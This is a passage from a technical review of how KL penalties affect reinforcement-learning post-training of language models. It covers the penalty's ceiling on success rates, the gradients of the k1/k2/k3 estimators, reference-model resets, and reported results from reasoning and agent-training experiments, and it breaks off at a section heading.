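The log-odds therefore rise by exactly 1/β, and an optimizer that solves the problem perfectly will stop there.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Ceiling if p₀ = 10% | Ceiling if p₀ = 0.1% | Ceiling if p₀ = 0.0001% |
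|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 0.3% | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 94% | 13% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 99.96% | 96% | 2.2% |
| 0.01 | about 10⁴³ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(The entries of 100% fall short by less than one part in 10³⁰.)

The abrupt change between β = 0.2 and β = 0.1 occurs because the KL penalty for always succeeding falls below the reward. A policy that always succeeds, and otherwise stays as close as possible to the reference model, has a KL divergence of log(1/p₀), which is 6.9 for p₀ = 0.1%. The penalty is therefore 1.4 at β = 0.2, which exceeds the reward of 1, but only 0.69 at β = 0.1.

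The same β therefore has different effects on different problems. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) suggests choosing a target success rate and calculating β from it. A target of 90% requires β = 0.23 if the model starts at 10%, and 0.45 if it starts at 50%. For a model that starts at 0.1%, the same formula gives 0.11. Within a single run, one value of β can let the model reach the target on easy prompts but prevent it from doing so on hard ones.

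The upper limit on β is lower when a common strategy already earns part of the reward. Suppose a common approach has probability 0.5 in the reference model and earns 0.75, while a better approach has probability 0.001 and earns 1. The optimal policy gives the better approach more probability only if β is below 0.25/log(500), about 0.04. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) derive this condition in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* and check it on a small example with two good regions. They predicted that the preferred region would switch at β = 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

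### The effect on speed

The ceiling describes the end of training. For the speed, take the exact gradient of J with respect to the log-odds. If Δ is the log-odds gained so far, the gradient is

p(1 − p)(1 − βΔ).

Without the KL penalty, the gradient with respect to the log-odds of success would be p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. The penalty multiplies this gradient by 1 − βΔ, where β is the penalty coefficient and Δ is the increase in log-odds since training began. The penalty has no effect at the first step, because Δ is zero. With β = 0.1, it removes 23% of the gradient when the success rate has risen from 0.1% to 1%, and 69% when the rate reaches 50%.

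In this model, the KL penalty mainly limits how high the success rate can go and adds relatively little to the learning time. Most of that time passes while success is rare, when p(1 − p) is tiny and progress is very slow with or without a penalty. If we follow the gradient in small steps from a success rate of 0.1% to 50%, the climb takes about 14% longer with β = 0.1 than with no penalty, and about 1% longer with β = 0.01. Even at β = 0.14, just below the value at which the policy could never reach 50%, it takes only about 25% longer.

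### Strategies that need several changes at once

The two-outcome model treats a strategy as a single behaviour that is either present or absent. A real strategy may combine several habits, none of which earns any reward alone, and this possibility favours the case against the KL penalty.

Suppose that success requires three habits, such as making a plan, checking intermediate results and starting again after an error. The reference model shows each one independently 10% of the time, so p₀ is again 0.1%. If q is the current probability of each habit and δ is the log-odds that each has gained, the gradient for one habit is

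q(1 − q)(q² − βδ).

The factor q² appears because a habit leads to reward only when the other two are also present. It starts at 0.01, whereas the corresponding factor for the single switch was 1. The penalty has no such factor because it applies whenever the policy uses a habit, including in attempts that fail.

At β = 0.1, the reward and penalty gradients cancel when q has risen from 10% to just 11.2%, and the success rate stalls at 0.14%. The single switch reached 96% with the same β and the same starting rate. Adopting all three habits would still score far higher on the penalized objective, at 0.31 compared with about 0.001 at the stalling point. But gradient ascent never gets there, because each small step in that direction from the stalling point increases the penalty more than the expected reward.

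With the starting success rate fixed at 0.1%, the largest β that allows the policy past 50% depends on the number of habits:

| Equally rare habits needed | Largest workable β |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 0.047 |
| 6 | 0.028 |

Just below these values, the penalty noticeably delays learning. With three habits and β = 0.04, the policy still learns, but at the worst point the penalty cancels 85% of the reward's effect on the policy.

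Sampling adds to the difficulty. When every attempt in a group fails, only the KL penalty updates the policy, and it pulls whatever habits those attempts contained back toward the reference model. The formulas above include such groups in their averages, but in an actual run rewards arrive in rare bursts, and the policy may lose part of its gains between them.

The trap depends on the habits being independent. A language model conditions on its own earlier text, so it could learn to check results only in attempts where it has already made a plan. The last habit then has the same gradient as the single switch, except that it is needed less often, and the model can learn the last habit first and work backwards. With fully conditional habits, the stall disappears and the ceiling returns to 96%. But all contexts share the same weights, so training in one context usually changes behaviour in others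 too, and real cases probably fall between independent and fully conditional habits.

### What the KL estimators really penalize

All of these calculations assume that the trainer follows the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref). Many don't. Trainers estimate the divergence from sampled tokens, usually with one of three formulas. With u = π_ref/π for the sampled token, they are

k1 = −log u,  k2 = ½ (log u)²,  k3 = u − 1 − log u.

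For samples from the current policy, k1 and k3 are unbiased estimates of the KL divergence, and k2 is slightly biased but less noisy than k1. A good estimate of the divergence can still have the wrong gradient, because the weights affect both the estimator's value for each token and which tokens the policy samples. Automatic differentiation of the loss captures only the first effect. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) derives the consequences for estimators in the loss, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares k1 and k3 in the loss and in the reward.

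Most of these papers call KL(π ‖ π_ref) the reverse KL and KL(π_ref ‖ π) the forward KL (Tang and Munos use "reverse" for the second). For a single choice, with samples from the current policy, the gradients are:

| Estimator and position | What the average gradient minimizes |
|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | reverse KL, as intended |
| k1 in the loss | nothing, since the gradient averages to zero |
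| k2 in the loss | reverse KL |
| k3 in the reward | reverse KL minus forward KL |
| k3 in the loss | forward KL |

The gradient of k1 is ∇ log π, which averages to zero for the same reason that a baseline term does, so the penalty in the second row contributes only noise. A paper that uses it can therefore report a value of β while effectively having no KL penalty. The fourth row is more dangerous because, far from the reference model, the forward KL can grow faster than the reverse KL, and subtracting it then drives the policy further away. Shah and colleagues saw partial or complete collapse with k3 in the reward at every β they tried, from 0.05 to 1.

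GRPO puts k3 in the loss. The gradient of u − 1 − log u is −u ∇ log π + ∇ log π. The second part averages to zero, and the first averages to the gradient of the forward KL. In the two-outcome model, the policy then settles where

p(1 − p) = β(p − p₀).

Starting from p₀ = 0.1%, the success rate ends at about 3% for β = 1, 80% for β = 0.2, 90% for β = 0.1 and 99% for β = 0.01. This penalty is much more lenient than the intended one when β is large and slightly stricter when β is small. When β is well below 1 and p₀ is much smaller than β, the ceiling on the success rate is about 1 − β and hardly depends on how rare the strategy was, because the forward KL averages over the reference model's responses. The penalty therefore depends mainly on how far the policy has abandoned old behaviour, and little on how improbable the new behaviour used to be.

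These figures are exact only if one token decides the strategy. For longer responses, the usual code sums the per-token estimates and ignores how an early token changes the divergence at later ones. Tang and Munos call the result a partial derivative at best. With k3, the result is a sum of forward KLs at positions the policy itself reached, which is neither the forward nor the reverse KL between whole responses.

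GRPO weakens the penalty further by dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This enlarges the advantage of a rare success but leaves a KL term in the loss unchanged. In the earlier example of one success among 64 responses, β is in effect about an eighth of its stated value. A policy would then escape many of the traps in the habit model, at least while success remains rare.

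### Whether an anchor protects exploration

Defenders of the KL penalty argue that it helps exploration, because a policy can only discover responses it samples, and training without the penalty may eliminate alternatives before they have produced a reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) formalises this argument. The negative KL divergence equals the policy's entropy plus a term favouring responses that are probable under the reference model, so the penalty contains an entropy bonus. The paper proves that the optimal policy gives every action some probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse.

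The proof is right, but "some probability" can be negligible. With rewards between 0 and 1, a response is guaranteed at least e^(−1/β) times its reference probability at the optimum. For a response that starts at 0.1%, that minimum is 0.04% at β = 1, about one in 22 million at β = 0.1, and effectively zero at β = 0.01. Raising β would protect alternatives better, but it would also limit how much the probability of a good strategy can grow, so no β both protects alternatives firmly and leaves a rare strategy free to take over.

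GX-Chen and colleagues go further, arguing that the optimum itself often concentrates on one kind of answer. If two answers are equally probable under the reference model, their rewards differ by 0.1 and β is 0.001, the better one becomes about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. If both answers are correct and receive the same reward, their ratio in the optimum equals their ratio in the reference model, whatever β is, so an answer that was 1,000 times rarer than the other remains so.

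That second result partly supports the defenders, though, because keeping a rare correct answer 1,000 times less likely than a common one is better than losing it, and without a penalty nothing holds that ratio in place. Dymetman points out that under plain REINFORCE, a policy that has memorized a single correct answer does as well as one that spreads over all of them. With a penalty, as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model restricted to correct answers, which keeps all the variety among them. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO without a penalty and finds that the correct answer with the highest starting probability eventually takes over completely.

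Training may not reach that varied optimum. Dymetman tried a toy problem in which a three-token sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The policy was too simple for its third token to depend on the first. The base model succeeded 35% of the time. At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on three of the nine correct sequences, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on one. Even a policy that could represent the ideal solution collapsed when training started from the base model with a small β, although starting from the solution for a moderate β reduced the collapse considerably.

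*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing expected reward. On this account, the KL penalty counteracts the pressure to collapse without removing it, and needs careful tuning to work. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) and *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) attribute the collapse to the direction of the divergence instead. They describe the reverse KL as "mode-seeking", meaning that it favours concentrating on one kind of good answer, and recommend other divergences. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a policy flexible enough to match its target will match it in either direction, so its answers will be varied only if the target is. Dymetman's toy policy lacked that flexibility, and real language models may lack it too. Both sides want to change the objective, and neither gives a reason to expect more variety from simply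 setting β to zero.

A theoretical result also favours the penalty. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves that the total shortfall from the best policy can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of attempts, which means very fast learning. But the shortfall is measured on the penalized objective, so the theorem doesn't show that the learned policy succeeds often. If β = 1, a policy that starts with a 0.1% success rate has no shortfall once it reaches about 0.3%.

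### Strategies the model never samples

Removing the penalty doesn't help if the starting probability of success, p, is effectively zero. The reward gradient with respect to the log-odds is p(1 − p), which is zero when p = 0, and Rad and colleagues show that under GRPO's dynamics a success rate of exactly zero stays at zero.

A softmax never assigns an output exactly zero probability, but in practice learning can fail well before the probability gets that low. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a particular film quotation and rewarded only the complete quotation. One model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time learned it after a plateau of 40 steps. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. Because these were different models, the starting rate may not fully explain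 the result, and the smaller one might have learned with more samples. Their remedy was a denser reward that gives credit for getting closer to the target, which supplies information that no choice of β can.

### When a penalty is strong enough to matter

This limit on discovery also limits how often the ceiling can matter. A strategy that turns up about once in N attempts has a p₀ of roughly 1/N. The intended penalty holds such a strategy below 50% only if

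β > 1/log N,

with success worth 1. For a strategy found once in a million attempts, the threshold is 0.072. At β = 0.04, the ceiling falls below 50% only for strategies rarer than one in 72 billion, which no trainer is likely to sample in the first place.

In the single-switch model, a penalty is strong when β is around 0.1 or more, and the complaint is about where training ends. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04 and Carrino and colleagues used 0.005, both below that threshold even before allowing for k3 and the standard deviation. Ahmadian and colleagues used 0.03 to 0.10, but with scores from a reward model, so their values need to be judged against the spread of those scores. If success needs several habits that the language model can't learn conditionally, a β of 0.03 to 0.05 can be strong enough to stall learning or slow it severely. When β is below about 0.01, this analysis gives little reason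 to expect a large gain from removing the penalty, unless the strategy needs many such habits.

The effect of a KL penalty depends on the reference model's confidence as well as on β. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports an extreme case from outside language modelling, in which the reference policy was nearly deterministic. The penalty's gradients exploded, and learning slowed or failed even though the reference policy's average action was good. If a reference language model had been fine-tuned until it almost always answered in one style, departures from that style would likewise incur a large penalty.

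A trainer can also keep β and change the reference model. The limit of 1/β on the gain in log-odds is measured from the reference model, so replacing that model with the current policy allows a further gain of 1/β. Zhang and colleagues update their reference model periodically for this purpose. With β = 0.2 and a strategy that starts at a probability of 0.1%, training to the optimum raises the probability to 13%. Replacing the reference model once at that point raises the maximum to 96%.

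## What reasoning experiments show about removing the KL penalty

If a KL penalty delays the discovery of rare strategies, a model should reach a given score sooner when trained without the penalty than with it. A higher final score is weaker evidence of such a delay, because a penalty can lower the best reachable score without slowing discovery much. Experiments on mathematical reasoning rarely separate the two effects, and most use problems the model already solves some of the time.

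### Open-Reasoner-Zero's three-way comparison

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran one of the most direct tests in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They trained Qwen2.5 base models on mathematics and reasoning problems with PPO, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They kept the critic and the clipped objective, but their main recipe updated the policy only once per batch, so clipping had practically no effect. Using the 7-billion-parameter model, they compared training with no KL penalty, with a penalty in the reward and with a penalty in the loss.

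The run without a penalty had the highest average score on MATH500, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond (two sets of competition mathematics and one of graduate-level science questions). Its responses also grew longer. Hu, Zhang and colleagues report that both forms of the penalty slowed training, which is evidence that removing it speeds up learning as well as raising the final score. But they present the results as curves and don't state the penalty's coefficient, β, so it's hard to say whether a penalty as light as 0.001 would have done the same harm. In a second comparison, on an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model, the best run again had no KL loss.

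A KL penalty in the reward may do some of its damage by discouraging long responses. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning models, notes that PPO's version adds up the divergence over all tokens and so may implicitly penalize length. Suppose the policy diverges from the reference model by an average of 0.01 per token. A 500-token response then loses 5β and a 10,000-token response loses 100β. If β is 0.01 and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the penalty cancels the long response's whole reward. The return for an early token includes the penalty for all later divergence, so the policy can reduce the penalty by stopping early instead of starting a long chain of reasoning. A penalty in the loss doesn't have this effect, because the usual code penalizes each token only for its own divergence.

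The comparison provides less evidence about sparse rewards, because Hu, Zhang and colleagues removed problems that a model never solved in a preliminary test, along with those it solved too often. For the final stage, they trained the 32-billion-parameter model on 13,000 hard problems, each solved fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts, but they didn't repeat the KL comparison on these problems.

Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32-billion-parameter model, trained without a KL penalty, scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, against 47.0% for a DeepSeek model trained from the same base, and needed a tenth as many training steps. The two projects also used different data and algorithms, so the reduction in steps can't be credited to removing the penalty.

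### DAPO and DeepSeek-R1 draw opposite conclusions from the same observation

*DAPO* (2025) drops the KL penalty because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can diverge greatly from its starting point, "thus this restriction is not necessary". In RLHF, by contrast, the aim is to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far. This is a good reason to expect a strong penalty to hinder reasoning training, but it doesn't show that a weak one does, or that nothing goes wrong without it.

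Reasoning experiments don't settle whether to remove the KL penalty either. DAPO reports the AIME 2024 score of Qwen2.5-32B after each addition to its training recipe. The score rises from 30% with ordinary GRPO to 36, 38, 41, 42 and finally 50%. None of these steps removes the KL penalty, so the 20-point gain isn't evidence for removing it.

DeepSeek's developers also noticed that the policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, but they responded by replacing the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model using GRPO with β = 0.001. Over 10,400 steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so a KL penalty is compatible with a very large improvement in reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't compare this schedule with a fixed reference model or with no penalty, so it's unclear whether the replacements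 helped.

### Why replacing the reference model removes the ceiling

A fixed reference model limits the gain in log-odds to 1/β, and each replacement allows a further gain of the same size. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) sets up a sequence of rounds in which each round's optimum becomes the reference for the next, with the penalty unchanged. Each round multiplies a response's weight by exp(R/β) again, so after m rounds,

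πₘ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(mR(y)/β).

This is the optimum for a single round with a penalty of β/m. For example, if a strategy starts at 0.1% and the penalty is strong (β = 0.5), the success rate after each of five rounds is 0.7%, 5%, 29%, 75% and 96%. Those five rounds give the same result as one round at β = 0.1, and more rounds can bring the success rate arbitrarily close to 100%.

The reference model can be replaced before the policy reaches each optimum. The penalty multiplies the reward gradient by 1 − βΔ, where Δ is the gain in log-odds since the last replacement. Replacing the reference model resets Δ to zero, which restores the gradient to full strength.

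Replacements can also free a policy from the trap in the three-habit model, where each habit stalls at 11.2% with β = 0.1. If the trainer replaces the reference model at that point, the habits climb to 13.0% and stall again. A second replacement takes them to 16.2%. After the third, the reward gradient exceeds the penalty all the way up, and the success rate rises from 0.4% to over 99.9%. (This follows the exact gradient. Sampling noise would make the climb less orderly.)

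The penalty still provides some stability because the reference model is always a recent version that worked. If a bad batch pushes the policy towards gibberish, the penalty pushes it back, as it would with a fixed reference model. But it no longer protects the original model's behaviour, since each new reference includes all the drift so far. If the policy has already deteriorated when the reference is replaced, the penalty then holds it to the deteriorated version.

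Variety can disappear in the same way. At the exact optimum, responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from round to round, so replacing the reference model doesn't by itself favour one correct answer over another. But if sampling noise has nearly eliminated a correct answer by the end of a round, a KL penalty toward the new reference model no longer pushes that answer's probability back up.

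### NVIDIA's prolonged training

These resets are central to NVIDIA's prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL). *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover ProRL, says standard training stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence from a fixed reference model comes to dominate the objective. ProRL therefore replaces the reference model with a recent snapshot of the policy and restarts the optimizer.

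The follow-up, *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), applies this to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. It uses GRPO with DAPO's wider upper clipping bound and prompt filtering, four updates per batch and a KL coefficient (β) of 0.0001. Training covered mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and took about 16,000 GPU-hours over eight successive runs. Scores rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles, although some of the puzzle gain came from the model learning to put answers in the required format.

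When the NVIDIA team extended the first run without changes, its score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. When they instead reset the reference model and the optimizer and continued with the same settings, the validation scores kept improving. This is good evidence that the reset helped, but the new reference model may not be the reason. The optimizer stores running averages of past gradients, and clearing them could have restored stability on its own. Later resets are harder to interpret because the team also changed the training data, the reward and the number of responses per prompt.

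It's also surprising that a penalty of 0.0001 could ever dominate. The 1/β limit would allow a gain of 10,000 in log-odds, far more than any strategy needs. In GRPO's loss, the gradient of a token's log-probability has the multiplier

A + β(u − 1),

if we leave out clipping, where A is the advantage and u is again π_ref/π for the token. For a token that has become more probable, u is between 0 and 1, so the penalty's pull is at most 0.0001 against an advantage that is typically around 1. For a token that has become much less probable, there is no such limit. If the reference model gives it a probability of 1% and the policy gives it one in a million, u is 10,000 and the pull is about 1.

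Such tokens are rare, so their average effect is small. The KL term can therefore dominate a batch when an extreme token occasionally appears, or when the net signal from the reward has almost vanished. The NVIDIA team observed sudden spikes in the divergence when progress stalled. If the spikes caused the stall, a reset helped by removing extreme penalties on rare tokens and had little to do with the ceiling on discovery.

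*Scaling Up RL* also compares GRPO with no KL penalty (β = 0) and with a small one (β = 0.0001). Without the penalty, entropy dropped sharply early in training and stayed low. The small penalty slowed the drop, but so did two alternatives, DAPO's wider clipping bound and an entropy bonus that switches on when needed. The comparison doesn't show which setting would have scored higher after 16,000 GPU-hours.

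The NVIDIA team argue that removing the penalty mostly suits base models, and that a model which already writes coherent reasoning benefits from keeping the penalty. This is plausible because training has to change more of a base model's behavior. The second Open-Reasoner-Zero comparison is a counterexample, since the Llama model was already instruction-tuned and still did best without a KL loss.

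### When β is already small

Several studies start with a penalty of 0.001 or less and find that setting it to zero changes little. Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aligned Reward*, trained Qwen3-1.7B for 500 steps on mathematics, with and without a penalty of β = 0.001. They used a version of GRPO that keeps clipping but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They tested three rewards: correctness alone, correctness plus a bonus for short responses (GRPO-O1), and correctness plus their own bonus for responses that depend closely on the question (SA-GRPO). The table shows average accuracy and response length in tokens over five benchmarks:

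| Method | Accuracy, β = 0.001 | Accuracy, β = 0 | Length, β = 0.001 | Length, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 53.37 | 53.97 | 763 | 779 |
| GRPO-O1 | 52.64 | 52.82 | 572 | 634 |
| SA-GRPO | 54.13 | 53.31 | 602 | 560 |

Removing the penalty raised accuracy by 0.6 and 0.2 points in the first two cases and lowered it by 0.8 in the third. With benchmarks of this size, the random choice of questions alone makes the difference between two averages uncertain by roughly half a point, and results would also vary between repeated training runs. Han and colleagues suggest that the direction of the change depends on which part of the reward dominates, but the differences are too small to need an explanation.

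*iGRPO* (2026), which tests a variant of GRPO that uses the model's own feedback, reaches much the same result. Its best overall score was 70.23% at β = 0.0001, and the other settings, including zero, were close behind. Its developers still chose zero because it made training simpler and used fewer computing resources.

The pattern is more consistent in *AGPO* (2026), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a group-based method that learns mainly from wrong answers, and compared β = 0, 0.0005 and 0.001. Accuracy on a single attempt fell with each increase in β on all five mathematics benchmarks, and the average dropped from 43.7% to 43.0% and then 42.5%. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts hardly changed, at 77.4%, 77.1% and 77.0%. Removing the penalty therefore made the model slightly more reliable on problems it could already solve, but there is little sign that it found new solutions.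 Over hundreds of steps, the run with β = 0 also began to get worse, as Zhu and colleagues had found when training only on wrong responses, so the gain depends on stopping training in time.

### Runs in which the penalty helped

*ReToolSQL* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from a small penalty early in training. It compares two runs that trained Gemma 4 E4B Instruct to translate questions into database queries. One run had no penalty, and the other used β = 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. The second run finished 2.09% ahead when the model always chose its most probable token, and 1.96% ahead when it took a vote among several answers.

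Without a penalty, entropy collapsed within 40 steps and accuracy stalled, while the run with the schedule continued to learn past step 100. Entropy still fell from 0.40 to 0.20 with the schedule, compared with a fall to 0.10 without the penalty. This is consistent with the argument in *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) that the usual values of β mainly slow the loss of entropy and don't prevent it. In this task, slowing the loss was enough to help. That result doesn't follow from the simple sparse-reward argument, which covers only the penalty's drawbacks and leaves out what a policy stops sampling during training. Because the schedule ends at zero, the penalty doesn't impose a permanent ceiling.

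*Where to Look* (2026) used single-turn GRPO to train a fine-tuned model to reach a target viewpoint in a scene. Success fell from 24.8% before this training to 15.0% with a KL coefficient of β = 0.05, and to 9.4% with β = 0.01. Success fell further with the weaker penalty because GRPO was making the model worse, and the stronger penalty only limited the damage. These results aren't a reason to use a penalty in a setup where reinforcement learning works.

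Removing the KL penalty hurt most in an experiment on a much smaller model. Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, trained a two-layer transformer to reverse a sequence of binary tokens, with a reward only when the whole sequence was correct. The reward is sparse, since a random guess at length 7 succeeds once in 128 attempts. At that length, GRPO ended with an error rate of 14.5% with the penalty and 66.6% without it. At length 8 the error rates were 27.6% and 92.5%, and on longer sequences GRPO without the penalty learned almost nothing.

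Kaddour calls the KL term GRPO's primary stabilizer under sparse reward. But this penalty measures the distance from the policy that generated the latest batch, so it works much like clipping and doesn't limit the total change over training. The network was also trained from scratch, with several passes over each batch. The experiment suggests that oversized updates are risky when successes are rare, but it doesn't directly test a penalty that keeps the policy close to a pretrained model.

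### Penalties that relax where the model needs to change

A trainer can also vary the penalty from one response or token to another. Ma and colleagues use the original model as an "online refiner", which either copies the policy's response or makes small corrections to it. If the corrected version earns a higher reward, training gives the policy an extra incentive to imitate it. The method therefore barely constrains good responses, however far the policy has moved from the original model.

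Ma and colleagues compared the refiner with an ordinary KL penalty and with no constraint, training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on dialogue and programming. All three versions used PPO with its critic and clipping. The reward levelled off under the ordinary penalty, rose and then collapsed without a constraint, and kept rising with the refiner. However, they had raised the learning rate until even the run with a standard penalty began to collapse, and then tuned β to stabilize that run. The unconstrained run wasn't adjusted in this way, so its collapse doesn't show that training without a penalty usually fails.

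In a second experiment, they added the refiner to DAPO and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. Average accuracy on four programming benchmarks rose from 25.2% to 29.3% with DAPO alone and to 33.0% with the refiner added. The refiner made training take 48% longer. Their settings list a KL coefficient of 0.01 for the DAPO run, although DAPO as published has no KL penalty. The refiner also supplies corrected programs for the model to imitate, and it is given each program's reward when writing the corrections. These corrected programs could account for much of the improvement, so the 3.7-point gain over DAPO is evidence that the whole method helps, but only weak evidence that loosening the constraint does.

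*SAGE* (2026) proposes reshaping the reference distribution itself, to give a better start to correct responses that are rare under the original model.

The best direct evidence of faster discovery comes from *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud, 2025). Despite its title, the paper keeps the penalty and weakens it only where the pretrained model's confidence is low. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud first trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out each step. They then trained it on eight-digit numbers using A2C, a reinforcement learning algorithm with a critic but no clipping, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer.

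Most of the written steps carry over to longer numbers. The model fails at a few "critical tokens", where it has to continue copying digits but is tempted to treat the number as if it had only seven. The pretrained model is also much less certain at these points. Vassoyan and colleagues therefore multiply the penalty at each token by

( (H_max − H) / H_max )ᵏ,

where H is the pretrained model's entropy at that position, H_max is the largest possible entropy and k is an exponent, set to 150 in the main experiment. The fraction is 1 when the model is completely certain. At a certainty of 0.999, the token keeps 86% of its penalty, at 0.99 it keeps 22%, and at 0.95 it keeps less than 0.1%.

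Accuracy rose considerably faster with the weighted penalty than with the standard one. The probability of the right choice at individual critical tokens also rose and stayed high with the weighted penalty, while under the standard penalty it repeatedly fell back towards its starting value. This is the mechanism we would expect to see if the argument against the penalty is correct.

The standard penalty was very strong, though, with a coefficient of 5 compared with 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1. The reward was also not especially sparse, since the model solved 49% of problems with two eight-digit numbers before reinforcement learning. So the experiment shows that a strong penalty can make a model slower to learn a few necessary changes, but not whether a weak one would.

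It also gives a reason not to remove the penalty everywhere. In a sweep averaged over nine runs per setting, exponents from 10 to 500 did slightly better than the standard penalty, though the error margins were wide. Performance began to decline at 1,000 and fell drastically at 10,000. At that exponent, a token with a certainty of 0.999 keeps less than 0.01% of its penalty, so the penalty effectively constrains only the most certain tokens. Vassoyan and colleagues didn't include a run with no penalty at all, but the drop suggests that this small model needed some protection for the steps it already did correctly.

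## What training tool-using agents shows

An agent is a language model that repeatedly writes an action, such as a search query or a few lines of code, and reads the result after a program carries it out. Agents are a harder test of the case against the safeguards than mathematics is, because they succeed less often, make longer attempts and have fewer tasks to practise on. Some teams that removed the KL penalty saw faster or steadier learning, while others found that their agents got worse without it.

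### Why agents are hard to train

AppWorld, a benchmark for agents, simulates nine everyday applications with 457 functions the agent can call. The agent writes and runs Python over dozens of turns, and unit tests then check whether the applications ended up in the right state. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that an average attempt in its main training run took 42.5 turns and nearly 11,000 tokens. Each attempt gets a single score, and when the baseline is the group average, every token the agent wrote gets the same advantage, so one wrong call at turn 30 can make the 29 good turns before it count as negative examples.

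Success is also rare on long tasks. If a task needs 40 correct turns in a row and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it succeeds in 13% of its attempts, and this falls to 1.5% if it gets each turn right 90% of the time.

The starting model may also lack the habit of using tools. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems. It solved 63.3% by reasoning alone but only 17.9% as an agent with tools. Fine-tuning on 3,000 recorded tool-use sessions raised its score with tools to 33.2%. They also tried a version of the model built for long reasoning, which hardly used the code interpreter at first. Reinforcement learning reduced its tool calls to almost none, because it could already solve many problems without them. When they fine-tuned it on the recorded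 sessions first, it used tools actively during reinforcement learning.

This kind of fine-tuning weakens the argument that a KL penalty prevents a model from discovering new behavior. It makes the behavior common before reinforcement learning begins, and the fine-tuned model normally becomes the reference model, so the penalty no longer discourages that behavior.

Finally, tasks are scarce, since each one needs a working environment and a program that checks the result. AppWorld has only 90 training tasks, so a long run must reuse each one many times.

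### When a group of attempts carries a signal

Suppose the reward is 1 for a complete success and 0 otherwise, and the baseline comes from a group of n attempts at the same task. If the attempts succeed independently with probability p, the chance that the group contains both a success and a failure is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The second term is the probability that all n attempts succeed, and the third is the probability that all of them fail. In either case the task contributes nothing to the reward gradient. Pu and colleagues call the remaining probability "signal coverage".

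| Success rate p | n = 8 | n = 32 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 34% | 81% | 96% |
| 1% | 8% | 27% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% | 6% |

The formula is symmetric, so a task the agent solves 99% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 1% of the time. The agent therefore gets little signal from hard tasks early in training and from mastered tasks later on.

When every attempt fails, no regularizer can supply the missing signal. Clipping only limits updates that come from the advantages, which are all zero. A KL penalty or an entropy bonus still produces a gradient, but the trainer computes it from the policy's probabilities and, for the KL penalty, those of the reference model, so it would be the same if a different action had been the right one. A regularizer can only change the chance that a later group contains a success, by preserving or reducing the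 variety of what the agent tries.

What does help is more attempts, easier tasks, demonstrations, or a reward that distinguishes between failures. Pu and colleagues recommend measuring the starting model's success rate on the hardest tasks and choosing n to reach a target coverage τ:

n ≥ ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p).

An agent that succeeds on 5% of its attempts at a task needs 32 attempts for an 80% chance of at least one success. At a success rate of 0.1%, it needs about 1,600, which few trainers would have the compute to run when each attempt takes 40 turns.

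Larger groups also make the signal steadier. At a 5% success rate, 83% of informative groups of 8 contain only one success, compared with 40% of informative groups of 32. With GRPO, a lone success in a group of 32 has an advantage of 5.6, while each failure has −0.18, so one lucky attempt can dominate the update for that task.

But the formula mainly supports making more attempts, and gives less reason to put them all in one group. If the policy barely changes between visits to a task, four visits with 8 attempts each have the same 81% chance of producing a success as one visit with 32. A comparison of group sizes therefore can't show that larger groups are better unless it holds the total number of attempts fixed.

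### Agents trained with fewer safeguards

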